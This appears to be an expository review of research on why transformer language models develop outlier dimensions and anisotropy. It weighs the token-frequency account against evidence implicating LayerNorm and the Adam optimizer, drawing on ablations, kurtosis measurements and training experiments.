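# Token frequency and anisotropy as causes of outlier dimensions in transformers

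## Outlier dimensions, anisotropy and token frequency defined

A transformer is a neural network that turns each piece of its input into a long list of numbers and then revises the list over a series of layers. In many transformer language models, a few positions in the list, called outlier dimensions, hold values far larger than the rest. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) described them in BERT, a text encoder Google released in 2018, and found that zeroing fewer than 0.0001% of its weights at those positions badly damages the model. Outliers also make compression harder. Storing activations (the values a network computes as it runs) as 8-bit integers requires a scale wide enough for the largest one, so a single huge value can waste most of the available levels, as *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points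 out.

Researchers disagree about why outlier dimensions form. One explanation is that they result from skewed token frequencies in the training text, where a few tokens are extremely common and most are rare. The best-known statement of this view is the title of a 2022 paper by Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*. Several researchers also attribute anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to point in similar directions, to this skew.

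### From token to logit

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In "Paris is the capital of France", for example, "capital" is a token. BERT-base, a version of BERT with 110 million parameters, looks up the row for "capital" in its embedding matrix, which has one row of 768 numbers for each of the about 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The model then adds a vector for the token's position and another for the text segment (first or second) it belongs to. At this point, the model has not used any information from the surrounding words.

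Twelve layers follow. Each contains a self-attention block, which mixes in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to what they received. Leaving normalization aside, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, write the computation of layer ℓ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

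where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state, the vector that the layer outputs for one token in context, and $F_\ell$ stands for the attention and feed-forward blocks together. A dimension, or coordinate, is one slot of this vector. Because the layers add to the vector, slot 308 in one layer feeds directly into slot 308 in the next, and an outlier can keep its index through most of the network. BERT-base has its outliers at 308 and 381, counting from zero.

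At the end the unembedding matrix $W$ turns the final hidden state into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. The logit of token $v$ is a dot product:

$$z_v = \sum_j W_{vj}\, h_j$$

A softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. If $h_j$ is very large for nearly every input, coordinate $j$ adds nearly the same amount to a given token's logit every time, and the entries $W_{vj}$ determine which tokens' logits it raises. This matters for the outliers that *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) found in the last layer of recent models. Some models, including two of the eight in that study (Gemma-9B and OPT-13B), use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding.

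BERT learns to predict masked tokens, about 15% of the input, from the tokens on both sides. GPT-2 and most later language models learn to predict the next token from the preceding ones. In both cases, training raises the logit of the correct token and lowers the logits of the others, so how often each token is the correct one affects the weights.

### LayerNorm and Adam

Transformers keep their vectors at a workable scale with layer normalization, or LayerNorm. For a vector $x$ with $m$ coordinates, LayerNorm computes the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ across the coordinates, and then

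$$\hat{x}_j = \frac{x_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad y_j = \gamma_j\,\hat{x}_j + \beta_j$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Each coordinate has its own learned scaling factor $\gamma_j$ and bias $\beta_j$, which are the same for every token. A large $\gamma_j$ stretches coordinate $j$'s variation across tokens, whereas a large $\beta_j$ shifts the coordinate by the same amount for all of them. Normalization alone permits fairly extreme values. In a vector of 768 coordinates, a single $\hat{x}_j$ can reach about 27.7, the square root of 767, if the others are all equal.

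Models differ in where they put this operation. BERT uses the post-LN arrangement and normalizes after each addition:

$$h' = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h + F(h))$$

GPT-2 uses pre-LN, which normalizes only the copy of the vector that goes into the block:

$$h' = h + F(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h))$$

(Here $F$ is one block, attention or feed-forward.) Every hidden state in BERT is therefore the output of a LayerNorm, and setting $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ to zero erases coordinate $j$ from the layer's output. Kovaleva and colleagues ablate an outlier in BERT-base this way, by zeroing two parameters in each of twelve layers. This would not work in GPT-2, where the sum passes on without normalization, so there they zero output weights of the feed-forward network instead. Pre-LN also does not bound the running sum, and single values in such models can reach the thousands. A final normalization rescales the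 vector before the unembedding.

Many newer models have replaced LayerNorm with RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. Five of the eight models that Macocco and colleagues examined, including Llama 3 and Mistral, use RMSNorm without a bias, so a definition of outliers that requires an extreme bias cannot apply to them without modification.

The parameters themselves come from training, usually with the optimizer Adam. For each parameter $\theta_i$, Adam makes the update

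$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_i}{\sqrt{\hat v_i} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m_i$ a running average of the parameter's gradient and $\hat v_i$ a running average of the squared gradient (both corrected for their start at zero). Dividing by the root of $\hat v_i$ means that a parameter with small but consistent gradients moves about as fast as one with large consistent gradients. Adam does this separately for every parameter, so its behaviour depends on the particular axes in which the network stores its vectors. Plain gradient descent has no such dependence, a difference that bears on why extreme values line up with single coordinates at all.

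### Token frequency

Zipf's law is the empirical rule that a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. The figures in the table are calculated from the exact form of the rule for a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and a corpus of one billion tokens. Real corpora depart from these figures, especially for the most and least common tokens.

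| Rank of token | Share of all tokens | Occurrences per billion | Share of this rank and all above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 92 million | 9.2% |
| 10 | 0.92% | 9.2 million | 27% |
| 100 | 0.092% | 920,000 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 0.0092% | 92,000 | 69% |
| 10,000 | 0.00092% | 9,200 | 90% |
| 30,000 | 0.00031% | 3,100 | 100% |

The hundred most common tokens make up nearly half the text, and the rarest two thirds of the vocabulary make up about a tenth. Measured numbers are similar. In the 50,000 Wikipedia passages that Macocco and colleagues used for testing, "the" and "a" together were the correct next token 7.5% of the time.

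Special tokens add to the skew. BERT's input format adds a classification marker (CLS) at the start of every sequence and two separator markers (SEP) within it. In a full sequence of 512 tokens, the two separators make up 0.4% of the input, which would rank SEP about 24th in the table. These special tokens are frequent and also have a fixed role in the input format, so it is hard to tell which of the two causes a model to treat them differently.

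"Frequency" has two meanings in this literature. Puccetti and colleagues compare the frequency of the input token with the activation it produces, while Macocco and colleagues study the frequency of the token the model predicts. These frequencies can differ. After the rare word "Burkina", the model may predict an equally rare token, but after "capital" it may well predict "of", which is much more common. Both groups estimated their frequencies. Puccetti and colleagues counted tokens in Wikipedia and a collection of books, which are close to BERT's training data. Macocco and colleagues used a Wikipedia corpus because most developers of the newer models have not published their training data.

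### Anisotropy

A set of vectors is isotropic if the vectors point evenly in all directions, and anisotropic otherwise. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) introduced the measure of anisotropy that most later work on transformers uses. It is the average cosine similarity between pairs of hidden states, taken from one layer, for word occurrences drawn at random from a corpus.

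$$A = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_x \cdot h_y}{\lVert h_x\rVert\,\lVert h_y\rVert}\right]$$

The average cosine similarity is 0 for isotropic vectors and approaches 1 as the vectors narrow into a cone. In GPT-2, Ethayarajh found an average of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer, where any two random words look almost identical by this measure. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) estimated 0.885 for the last layer from 500,000 token pairs. The average was about 0.1 for the older static word vectors Word2Vec and GloVe, which give each word one vector regardless of context.

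The expected dot product of two independent draws equals the squared length of their mean vector. If the hidden states have similar lengths, $A$ is therefore roughly the squared length of the mean divided by the average squared length of a hidden state. It mostly measures how far the mean is from the origin, and one coordinate with a very large average can account for most of that distance. *IsoScore* (2021) points out that subtracting the mean from every vector reduces the average cosine to about zero, even if the remaining variation runs along a few directions. A low score after centring is therefore poor evidence that a model uses its space evenly.

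Measured anisotropy also depends on how the vectors are sampled. An average over word occurrences weights each token by its frequency in the corpus, so rare tokens barely affect it. Work on representation degeneration, the drift of most output token embeddings into a narrow cone during training, looks instead at the rows of the unembedding matrix. Each token counts once there, however rare it is, and rare tokens dominate the result. Evidence about one kind of anisotropy therefore may not apply to the other.

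### What different studies call an outlier

The studies behind the frequency debate use at least five criteria, some on parameters and some on activations.

| Study | Term | What it examines | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues | Outlier dimension | Parameters of each layer's output LayerNorm | Scaling factor and bias both at least 3 standard deviations from the layer's mean, in at least half the layers | 308 and 381 in BERT-base |
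| Puccetti and colleagues | Outlier dimension | The same parameters, plus accuracy on a task | The same test of magnitude, plus at least five times the damage when ablated | 77 and 588 in RoBERTa-base |
| Timkey and van Schijndel | Rogue dimension | Each coordinate's contribution to the average cosine similarity | Dominates the total; no fixed threshold, usually 1 to 5 coordinates | 667 in the last layer of XLNet |
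| Macocco and colleagues | Final-layer outlier dimension | Last-layer activations over 50,000 passages | Median absolute activation in the top 1% of all values in the layer | 36 of 5,120 coordinates in Pythia-12B |
| Sun and colleagues | Massive activation | A single value at a single token | Magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median of the hidden state | 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B, at the first token and the first full stop or line break |

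Which coordinates count as outliers depends on the details of each rule. In BERT-base, five coordinates (92, 145, 225, 308 and 381) have extreme scaling factors, but only 308 and 381 also have extreme biases. Kovaleva and colleagues had to loosen their rule for two of their six BERT-type models. They lowered the required share of layers to a third for BERT-large, and the threshold to two standard deviations for RoBERTa, a later model of the same design. Puccetti and colleagues concede that the original definition is "not entirely formal". They also require that removing an outlier damages the model, because some coordinates are large enough to qualify but can be removed without harm. They measure the damage on MNLI, a benchmark in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. This requirement makes the claim that "removing outliers hurts the model" partly true by definition.

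A coordinate qualifies as a final-layer outlier dimension only if at least half its values are in the top 1% of activations, so at most 2% of coordinates can qualify, or 102 in a layer of 5,120. The eight models have between 4 and 38. The criterion is relative, since some activations always fall in the top 1%, and it tests whether they keep falling in the same coordinates. These dimensions also have large values in absolute terms, on average more than eight standard deviations above the mean.

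Unlike an outlier dimension, a massive activation is a single value at one token and one coordinate. In Sun and colleagues' LLaMA2-7B example, at most four of about 40,000 values in a hidden layer qualify. The largest exceeds 2,600, while the median is 0.2. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the appearance of massive activations to one input channel of a particular feed-forward network. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary here too. Sun and colleagues allow "at least or around" 1,000 times the median, while *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) treats this as a strict minimum. Chen and colleagues, who also use a strict cut-off, found that 20 of 24 recent open checkpoints pass it. Qwen2.5-1.5B fails despite a peak of 7,968 because the median at that token is 13.9, which gives a ratio of about 574.

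Where researchers have compared the sets directly, the overlap is often small or absent. Sun and colleagues searched LLaMA2-7B and 13B for "outlier features" using an earlier rule from Tim Dettmers and colleagues (magnitude above 6 at more than 25% of layers and 6% of tokens, in over 90 of 100 sequences). They found 10 in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, and none was a coordinate that has massive activations. In XLNet, one coordinate accounts for more than 97% of the average cosine similarity in the last layer, yet Timkey and van Schijndel report that removing it barely changes the model's predictions. It would clearly count as a rogue dimension but would probably fail the test of damage. Macocco and colleagues note that most of their last-layer outliers are not outliers in earlier layers, so these would not meet the BERT studies' requirement of consistency across layers. Their method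 also could not detect a coordinate that is extreme only at the first token, because they record activations at the end of a 100-word passage.

BERT-base is the main exception, since coordinates 308 and 381 pass both the parameter test and the damage test and also carry large activations for most tokens. Much of the evidence for the frequency account also comes from this model. A cause established for those two coordinates might not explain the first-token spikes in LLaMA2 or the last-layer outliers in Pythia. The effect of removing outliers already differs between models. BERT predicts frequent tokens more often without its outliers, but Macocco and colleagues found that most of the newer models they studied predict them less often. They suggest that the different architectures and criteria may be the reason.

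### The frequency account as a chain of claims

Puccetti and colleagues conclude that outliers arise from the "highly skewed token frequency distribution" of training text and that the transformer architecture as such is not to blame. Their section on limitations is more careful. It warns that the correlation they found may have hidden covariates and does not establish the token distribution as the cause. The account is easier to judge as a series of separate claims, because some can be true while others are false:

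1. Token frequencies in pretraining data are heavily skewed, with special tokens near the top. Counting tokens settles this.
2. The skew drives the embeddings of frequent and rare tokens apart in a systematic way during training. The gradients of the training loss should imply such a shift, and embedding matrices saved along the way should show it.
3. Training concentrates the effect in a few fixed coordinates. This is a substantial extra step, because a shift spread over hundreds of coordinates would make the embeddings just as anisotropic without creating any outlier dimension. The LayerNorm parameters and the optimizer are the places to look for what does the concentrating.
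4. The outlier coordinates produce most of the measured anisotropy. Removing them and repeating the measurement tests this.
5. Activations at those coordinates vary with the frequency of the token the model is reading. A correlation can support this, provided that position, punctuation and special tokens do not account for it.
6. Pretraining on data with a different token distribution weakens or removes the outliers. This is the most direct test of cause, and it works only if the altered data do not also make the model worse in general.
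7. The outliers help the model to predict frequent tokens. Ablation in the last layer can show such a use, but a coordinate might have grown large for some other reason and acquired the use afterwards.

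## How LayerNorm and the optimizer keep one coordinate large

The skew in token frequency affects the gradients of every parameter in a model, so it doesn't obviously explain why one coordinate out of 768 becomes extreme while others stay ordinary. If frequency causes outlier dimensions, something else must concentrate its effect. LayerNorm and Adam are the main candidates.

### The parameters at 308 and 381 in BERT-base

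A LayerNorm output, $\gamma_j\hat{x}_j + \beta_j$, can be large because the scaling factor $\gamma_j$, the bias $\beta_j$, or the normalized input $\hat{x}_j$ is large. Kovaleva and colleagues list both parameters for the output LayerNorm of every layer in BERT-base in an appendix. The table omits the average bias, which is between −0.04 and −0.02 in every layer.

| Layer | Average scaling factor | Scaling factor at 308 | Scaling factor at 381 | Bias at 308 | Bias at 381 |
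|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.756 | 0.343 | 0.404 | −1.325 | 0.144 |
| 2 | 0.870 | 0.400 | 0.374 | −0.678 | 0.277 |
| 3 | 0.851 | 0.408 | 0.549 | −0.070 | 0.118 |
| 4 | 0.811 | 0.562 | 0.388 | 0.075 | 0.114 |
| 5 | 0.840 | 0.615 | 0.360 | 0.200 | −0.083 |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.692 | 0.411 | 0.403 | −0.394 |
| 7 | 0.834 | 0.752 | 0.375 | 0.785 | −0.337 |
| 8 | 0.810 | 1.163 | 0.335 | 0.959 | 0.304 |
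| 9 | 0.831 | 1.618 | 0.262 | 0.129 | 0.695 |
| 10 | 0.801 | 1.437 | 0.254 | −0.415 | 0.258 |
| 11 | 0.817 | 1.671 | 0.185 | −0.667 | 1.234 |
| 12 | 0.633 | 0.273 | 0.536 | 0.225 | −0.021 |

The scaling factors at these coordinates are small in most layers. At 308 the scaling factor is among the 16 smallest of all 768 in eight layers, and it is above average only in layers 8 to 11, where it is the largest. At 381 it is among the ten smallest in every layer. Both coordinates count as outliers because the three-standard-deviation rule covers values far below the mean as well as far above it. Coordinate 308 meets the rule on both parameters in eight layers, and 381 does in seven.

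Layer 9 shows the effect of a large scaling factor. A normalized input of 2 becomes 0.831 × 2 − 0.035 = 1.63 in an average coordinate and 1.618 × 2 + 0.129 = 3.37 in coordinate 308. An input of −2 becomes −1.70 and −3.11, respectively. The larger scaling factor gives coordinate 308 roughly double the range of an average coordinate, and it amplifies any existing differences between tokens by the same proportion.

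At coordinate 381 in layer 11, the bias matters more. Inputs between −2 and 2 produce outputs between 0.86 and 1.60, so the coordinate is unusual in having a positive value of similar size for nearly every token. The values themselves are not extreme, since an average coordinate ranges from −1.67 to 1.59 on the same inputs.

Each layer's output is part of the next layer's input, so these effects can build up. Suppose the attention and feed-forward blocks added nothing and only these twelve LayerNorms acted on the vector. Each layer would then multiply the size of coordinate 308, relative to an average coordinate, by the ratio of coordinate 308's scaling factor to the average coordinate's. In layers 8 to 11 the ratios are 1.44, 1.95, 1.79 and 2.05, which multiply to about 10. But in layers 1 to 7 they multiply to about 1/26, so a large value at the start would have mostly disappeared before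 layer 8.

Kovaleva and colleagues plotted BERT-base's layer outputs for a random Wikipedia passage and saw high values at dimension 308 in most layers and at dimension 381 in layers 7 to 10. In layers 7 to 10, LayerNorm's scaling factors at 381 are below 0.4 and its biases are modest, so the normalized input must already have been large. LayerNorm probably shrinks an outlier that other components supply in these layers. Possible sources include the second LayerNorm in each layer, which follows attention, and the feed-forward output matrix, both of which have abnormal weights at 308 and 381.

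In preliminary experiments, Kovaleva and colleagues also zeroed the weights for these coordinates in the embedding layers or the linear layers, and found no significant effect on performance or on the hidden states. Those components may still contribute to the outliers, because zeroing one of them removes only its own contribution to the coordinate, while zeroing the output LayerNorm erases the coordinate whatever its source. But the result does suggest that the outliers are not simply a feature of the token embeddings that later layers pass along.

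### What BERT loses without its outliers

Kovaleva and colleagues removed both coordinates from BERT-base by zeroing 48 parameters, then measured the model's loss at predicting masked tokens in WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. The loss rose from 2.30 to 4.53, which means the probability the model gave the correct token fell from about 10% to about 1% (geometric means). When they removed two random coordinates instead, the loss averaged 2.31 over 1,000 draws.

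The damage was larger in some other models. RoBERTa's loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85 without two coordinates, and multilingual BERT's rose from 1.93 to 6.92 without three. BERT-small's rose only from 2.26 to 2.93. Without its two coordinates, RoBERTa even replaced several unmasked words with unrelated ones in a sentence about the release of *Ghostbusters*.

To test whether size alone explains the effect, Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the 24 largest scaling factors in BERT-base and the matching biases, again 48 parameters. The loss was 2.74, compared with 3.42 when they zeroed the 24 largest biases and the matching scaling factors. They conclude that having the extreme parameters at the same index across layers also matters. The comparison is imperfect because the sets overlap. Coordinate 308 or 381 has the largest bias in eight of the twelve layers, so selecting by bias zeroes some of the same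 parameters.

Other results support the point about consistency. Zeroing the outliers in only the first layer or only the last did little harm, but the loss rose steadily as the ablation covered more layers. Since each layer adds to the vector it receives, the remaining layers can presumably restore much of what ablating one layer removes.

BERT-base performs much worse if the outliers are removed after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task), but only slightly worse if they are removed before it. Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned the model on tasks from the GLUE benchmark and then zeroed both coordinates. Scores fell by 44.1 points on sentence similarity, 32.3 on judging grammaticality and 27.9 on MNLI. Puccetti and colleagues repeated the MNLI test with five fine-tuning runs, and accuracy fell from 84.5% to 58.4%. When Kovaleva and colleagues removed the coordinates before fine-tuning,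 the model recovered almost completely, losing between 0.7 and 2.9 points per task. Their text gives an average loss of 1.1 points, but the figures in their table average about 1.5.

The recovery makes it unlikely that dimensions 308 and 381 store information the model cannot represent elsewhere. A simpler explanation is that the other weights had adjusted to these two large values, and fine-tuning let them adjust to the loss. But GLUE is a weak test of this. Kovaleva and colleagues note that even a randomly initialized BERT can learn these tasks fairly well, so a model could lose much of what it learned in pretraining and still score close to the baseline.

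The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker. Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the feed-forward output weights for one coordinate across a 770-million-parameter GPT-2, and the loss rose from 3.0 to 3.2. Removing two coordinates from XLNet raised its loss from 5.2 to 8.4. The GPT-2 ablation zeroed about 185,000 parameters, or 0.024% of the weights, compared with 24 parameters for one coordinate in BERT-base. Kovaleva and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's size makes it more robust, and report that removing six coordinates together multiplied its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by more than 300. The method may also partly explain the small effect of removing one coordinate. GPT-2's attention blocks still write to the coordinate after the feed-forward weights are zeroed, so the ablation does not erase it as it would in BERT.

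### When the outliers appear

Google's original BERT release included no copies of the model saved partway through pretraining, so Kovaleva and colleagues trained their own BERT-medium, with 8 layers and 512 coordinates, on a collection of books. The LayerNorm scaling factors and biases began to spread out after about 50,000 steps. The training loss began to fall at roughly the same time, and they left open whether one change caused the other. By the end of training, only coordinate 417 had both an extreme scaling factor and an extreme bias, whereas the published BERT-medium has two such coordinates.

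Puccetti and colleagues point out that step 50,000 is also the end of warm-up, the initial phase of training in which the learning rate climbs to its maximum. The outliers, the improvement in the loss and the peak learning rate therefore coincide, and one run cannot separate them.

Puccetti and colleagues studied MultiBERTs, a set of BERT-base models that Google researchers trained from different random starting points and saved every 20,000 steps early in training. The model they chose has outliers at dimensions 218 and 674. At each checkpoint, they fine-tuned the model on MNLI and then removed the outliers. Removing 218 clearly hurt accuracy from about step 80,000 onward. Removing 674 alone did not, although it may have become more important after a million steps. Kovaleva and colleagues' figure of 50,000 steps marks when the parameters became unusual, whereas the 80,000 figure marks when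 a fine-tuned model came to depend on them.

*Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) also found that outlier coordinates emerge early in language model pretraining. This timing fits the frequency explanation, because a model can learn which tokens are common before it learns much else, but it fits an optimizer-based explanation equally well, because the learning rate is highest early on.

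The position of the outliers is more informative than the timing. Kovaleva and colleagues noticed that two published BERT-base models with the same configuration, one from Google and one from Hugging Face, have outliers at different coordinates and with opposite signs. The MultiBERTs model has them at another pair of coordinates. Token frequencies cannot explain why one model has an outlier at coordinate 308 and another at 218, because nothing in the text refers to a coordinate. The coordinate must depend on accidents of training such as the random initialization. Frequency could still determine whether a model develops outliers or how large they grow.

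### LayerNorm as amplifier

In *Outlier Suppression*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2022) examined the LayerNorm that follows attention in a BERT fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Its scaling factor and output both spike at coordinate 308. The outputs run from about −60 to 0, while the biases are only between about 0 and 3. Normalization alone cannot produce a value larger than about 27.7 in magnitude, so the scaling factor must be at least about 2.2. That is much larger than any in the table for the output LayerNorm, and this LayerNorm may be one of the places where coordinate 308 regains its size.

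Wei and colleagues then divided the scaling factor out of the LayerNorm:

$$x'_j = \hat{x}_j + \frac{\beta_j}{\gamma_j}$$

LayerNorm's scaling factor can be divided out of its output and multiplied back in at the following operations without changing the function the model computes. The output without the scaling factor, $x'$, had weaker outliers and lost less in compression. After compression to 6 bits per value, its cosine similarity to the uncompressed version was between 98.7% and 99.4% in every layer, compared with 93.3% to 98.6% for the ordinary output. Some outliers remained in $x'$, so part of the excess was already in the input.

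LayerNorm applies the same parameters to every token, so it cannot by itself make coordinate 308 larger for commas than for rare nouns. It can only amplify a difference that is already in its input. Wei and colleagues observed such differences, with the sharpest outliers at separators and commas. They suggest that uneven token frequency in pretraining might be the reason, but they did not test this because changing pretraining would have been too expensive. In their view, LayerNorm explains why certain coordinates are large, and token frequency may explain why they are largest at certain tokens.

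Later experiments show that outliers do not need LayerNorm's parameters at all. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, trained a 200-million-parameter language model at Anthropic with a simplified normalization:

$$y_j = \alpha\,\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}}$$

RMSNorm with a single learned scale $\alpha$ for all $d$ coordinates cannot give any coordinate its own scaling factor. A model with this normalization performed as well as one with standard LayerNorm, and its outliers were as strong or slightly stronger. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) fixed the scale at 1, which leaves the normalization with no trainable parameters. This variant had the most extreme outliers of the normalization variants compared in the paper.

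The abnormal parameters in BERT are thus one way a model can carry an outlier. They may help sustain the outliers at dimensions 308 and 381, and the ablations show that BERT depends on the values that pass through them. But a model without such parameters also develops outliers.

### Adam and the choice of axes

Elhage and colleagues asked why extreme values line up with individual coordinates. Apart from normalization, every part of a transformer reads from the hidden state and writes to it through a matrix. Rotating the hidden states and adjusting these matrices to match would therefore change the numbers in every coordinate but leave the model's function the same. Since nothing in the architecture favours the original axes, a strong feature should point in a roughly random direction and put only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size into each of the $d$ coordinates, which is less than 3% in their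 model with 1,280 coordinates. Instead, they found 20 to 60 coordinates with values above 6 in a typical layer.

Their measure of this alignment is kurtosis, which indicates how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For the coordinates $x_1, \dots, x_d$ of one hidden state with mean $\mu$,

$$K = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^2\right)^2}$$

The coordinates of a vector in a random direction have nearly a normal distribution, for which $K$ is 3. Because $K$ uses fourth powers, a few large values can raise it greatly. (Many papers report excess kurtosis, which is $K-3$.) In the trained model, the average $K$ over tokens was far above 3, but it dropped to almost exactly 3 when Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to the same hidden states. The rotation preserved the length of every vector, but the large values no longer lined up with the axes.

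Some researchers had suggested that limited numerical precision makes it useful to keep features of different sizes in separate coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues rotated the weights of a trained model, which barely changed its loss of about 3.02. They also trained two models with fixed rotations built in, and both learned as well as the baseline. The first used the same rotation wherever a block read from or wrote to the hidden state. Its hidden states had a kurtosis of about 3, but the outliers reappeared in the rotated coordinates that the blocks worked in. The second used a different rotation at each point, and the outliers nearly disappeared.

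So the outliers follow the axes in which the model stores its weights, and they become strong only if all the layers share the same axes. After eliminating other explanations, Elhage and colleagues considered Adam the strongest remaining influence that depends on the axes. They describe this conclusion as provisional because they could not exclude a mechanism they had not thought of.

The direction of Adam's step depends on the choice of axes, while the direction of a gradient descent step does not. Suppose a model has two parameters and the gradient is always (1, 0.1). Plain gradient descent moves ten times as far along the first axis as along the second. Adam divides each component by its own typical size, so it moves equally far along both, in the direction (1, 1). If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient has components of about 0.78 and 0.64, and Adam again moves equally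 far along both of the new axes. In the original coordinates, that step points along (1, 0) instead of (1, 1).

The example does not explain why large values collect in a few coordinates. Equal-sized steps along every axis might seem more likely to spread a feature across many coordinates. In a LessWrong post following up the Anthropic work, Caples and Neuhaus list the exact mechanism inside Adam as an open problem.

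Caples and Neuhaus directly tested whether Adam is responsible. They trained a 12-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a dataset of simple synthetic children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with gradient descent. Both models reached the same loss, although gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps. Caples and Neuhaus call the result conclusive. It is strong evidence that Adam is necessary for the alignment in this model and dataset, but the experiment is very small. It is also hard to repeat at scale, because few people would train a large model with gradient descent if it took 16 times as long.

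There is also a limit to what kurtosis can detect. A model could have one enormous direction shared by nearly all tokens and still have a kurtosis of 3, provided that the direction is spread over hundreds of coordinates. The rotation experiments by Elhage and colleagues show exactly how this can happen. When an experiment reports that outliers vanish without Adam, this may mean that the large component is gone, or it may mean that it no longer lies along an axis. Token frequency could produce the large direction and Adam could turn it into an outlier dimension. (Adam may also move the average token embedding away from the origin, but that is a separate effect.)

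### Normalization and similar hidden states

He and colleagues connect these results to the similarity between hidden states. They define kurtosis slightly differently. For each coordinate they first compute $s_j$, the root mean square of its values over many tokens, and then

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(X) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}$$

The measure ranges from 1, when all coordinates have equal magnitude, to $d$, when only one coordinate is nonzero. Their figures are therefore not comparable with those of Elhage and colleagues.

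Let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each of $n$ tokens and one column for each of $d$ coordinates, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. He and colleagues derive the identity

$$n^2 d\;\mathrm{Kurt}(X) + \sum_{i\neq j}\left(X^\top X\right)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}\left(XX^\top\right)_{\alpha\beta}^2$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the squared dot products between the hidden states of all pairs of tokens. It equals $nd^2$ if different tokens have orthogonal hidden states and $n^2d^2$ if all tokens have the same hidden state. So if the hidden states become more similar, the left-hand side must grow, through either the kurtosis or the second term, which measures how strongly different coordinates vary together.

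If every token has the hidden state (1, 1, …, 1), the kurtosis is 1 and there are no outliers. If every token instead has $\sqrt{d}$ in the same coordinate and zero elsewhere, the kurtosis is $d$. The average cosine similarity is 1 in both cases. A rotation turns one case into the other without changing the right-hand side, so whatever determines which case occurs must depend on the coordinate axes. As He and colleagues acknowledge, their argument that similar hidden states encourage outliers is not fully rigorous for this reason.

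In practice, extreme outliers and high similarity between inputs occurred together in training runs with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. In a 1.2-billion-parameter pre-LN model, the layer with the most extreme outliers had a kurtosis above 1,000 and an average similarity between inputs above 0.8. The two measures peaked at about the same time in training, and shrinking what each block adds to the hidden state lowered both.

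Removing normalization had a larger effect. The Outlier Protected block, designed by He and colleagues, drops the standard normalization layers. To keep training stable, it scales down each block's contribution and normalizes the vectors that attention compares. At 1.2 billion parameters, the model matched the standard design's perplexity of 13.9, and its kurtosis peaked at about 20. At 7 billion parameters, the standard model's kurtosis averaged more than 600 across layers, while the new design's stayed below 10 with about the same loss.

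This is compatible with the result of Elhage and colleagues, who ruled out LayerNorm only as the reason outliers align with coordinate axes. They could do so because their simplified normalization has no parameters tied to single coordinates, but it still rescales every vector. When He and colleagues removed the rescaling, the outliers shrank. They attribute extreme outliers to an interaction between normalization layers and optimizers that scale each parameter's updates separately.

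They then varied the optimizer, and each change that made it less adaptive or less aggressive reduced the outliers. Lowering the maximum learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 helped and did not slow training. Raising Adam's constant $\epsilon$, which reduces the boost to parameters with small gradients, also helped. SOAP reduced the outliers most. It computes rotated axes from the gradients during training, runs AdamW in those axes, and then rotates the update back, so its step sizes still adapt, but no longer along the axes of the stored weights.

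### Training on the same text without outliers

He and colleagues' most direct comparison for frequency uses 125-million-parameter models with the design of OPT, a family of language models from Meta. All were trained on BookCorpus and Wikipedia, essentially the same text as BERT. The table gives the kurtosis for three architectures, averaged over layers. Gated attention, an earlier design for reducing outliers, lets a model switch off the output of its attention heads. The first four rows are cumulative, and the SOAP row differs from the third only in the optimizer.

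| Training settings | Pre-LN | Gated attention | Outlier Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, default | 25.6 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| No dropout (random zeroing during training) | 46.7 | 28.8 | 7.1 |
| Higher learning rate | 61.4 | 28.8 | 12.0 |
| Larger $\epsilon$ | 43.6 | 16.0 | 6.0 |
| SOAP instead of AdamW | 5.1 | 16.7 | 1.2 |

The token frequencies are the same in all fifteen cases, but the kurtosis ranges from 1.2, close to the minimum, to 61.4, so skewed frequency alone is not enough to produce outlier dimensions. The models with weak outliers still learned. Replacing AdamW with SOAP in the pre-LN model cut the kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and lowered the perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. With gated attention, however, SOAP did no better than a larger $\epsilon$.

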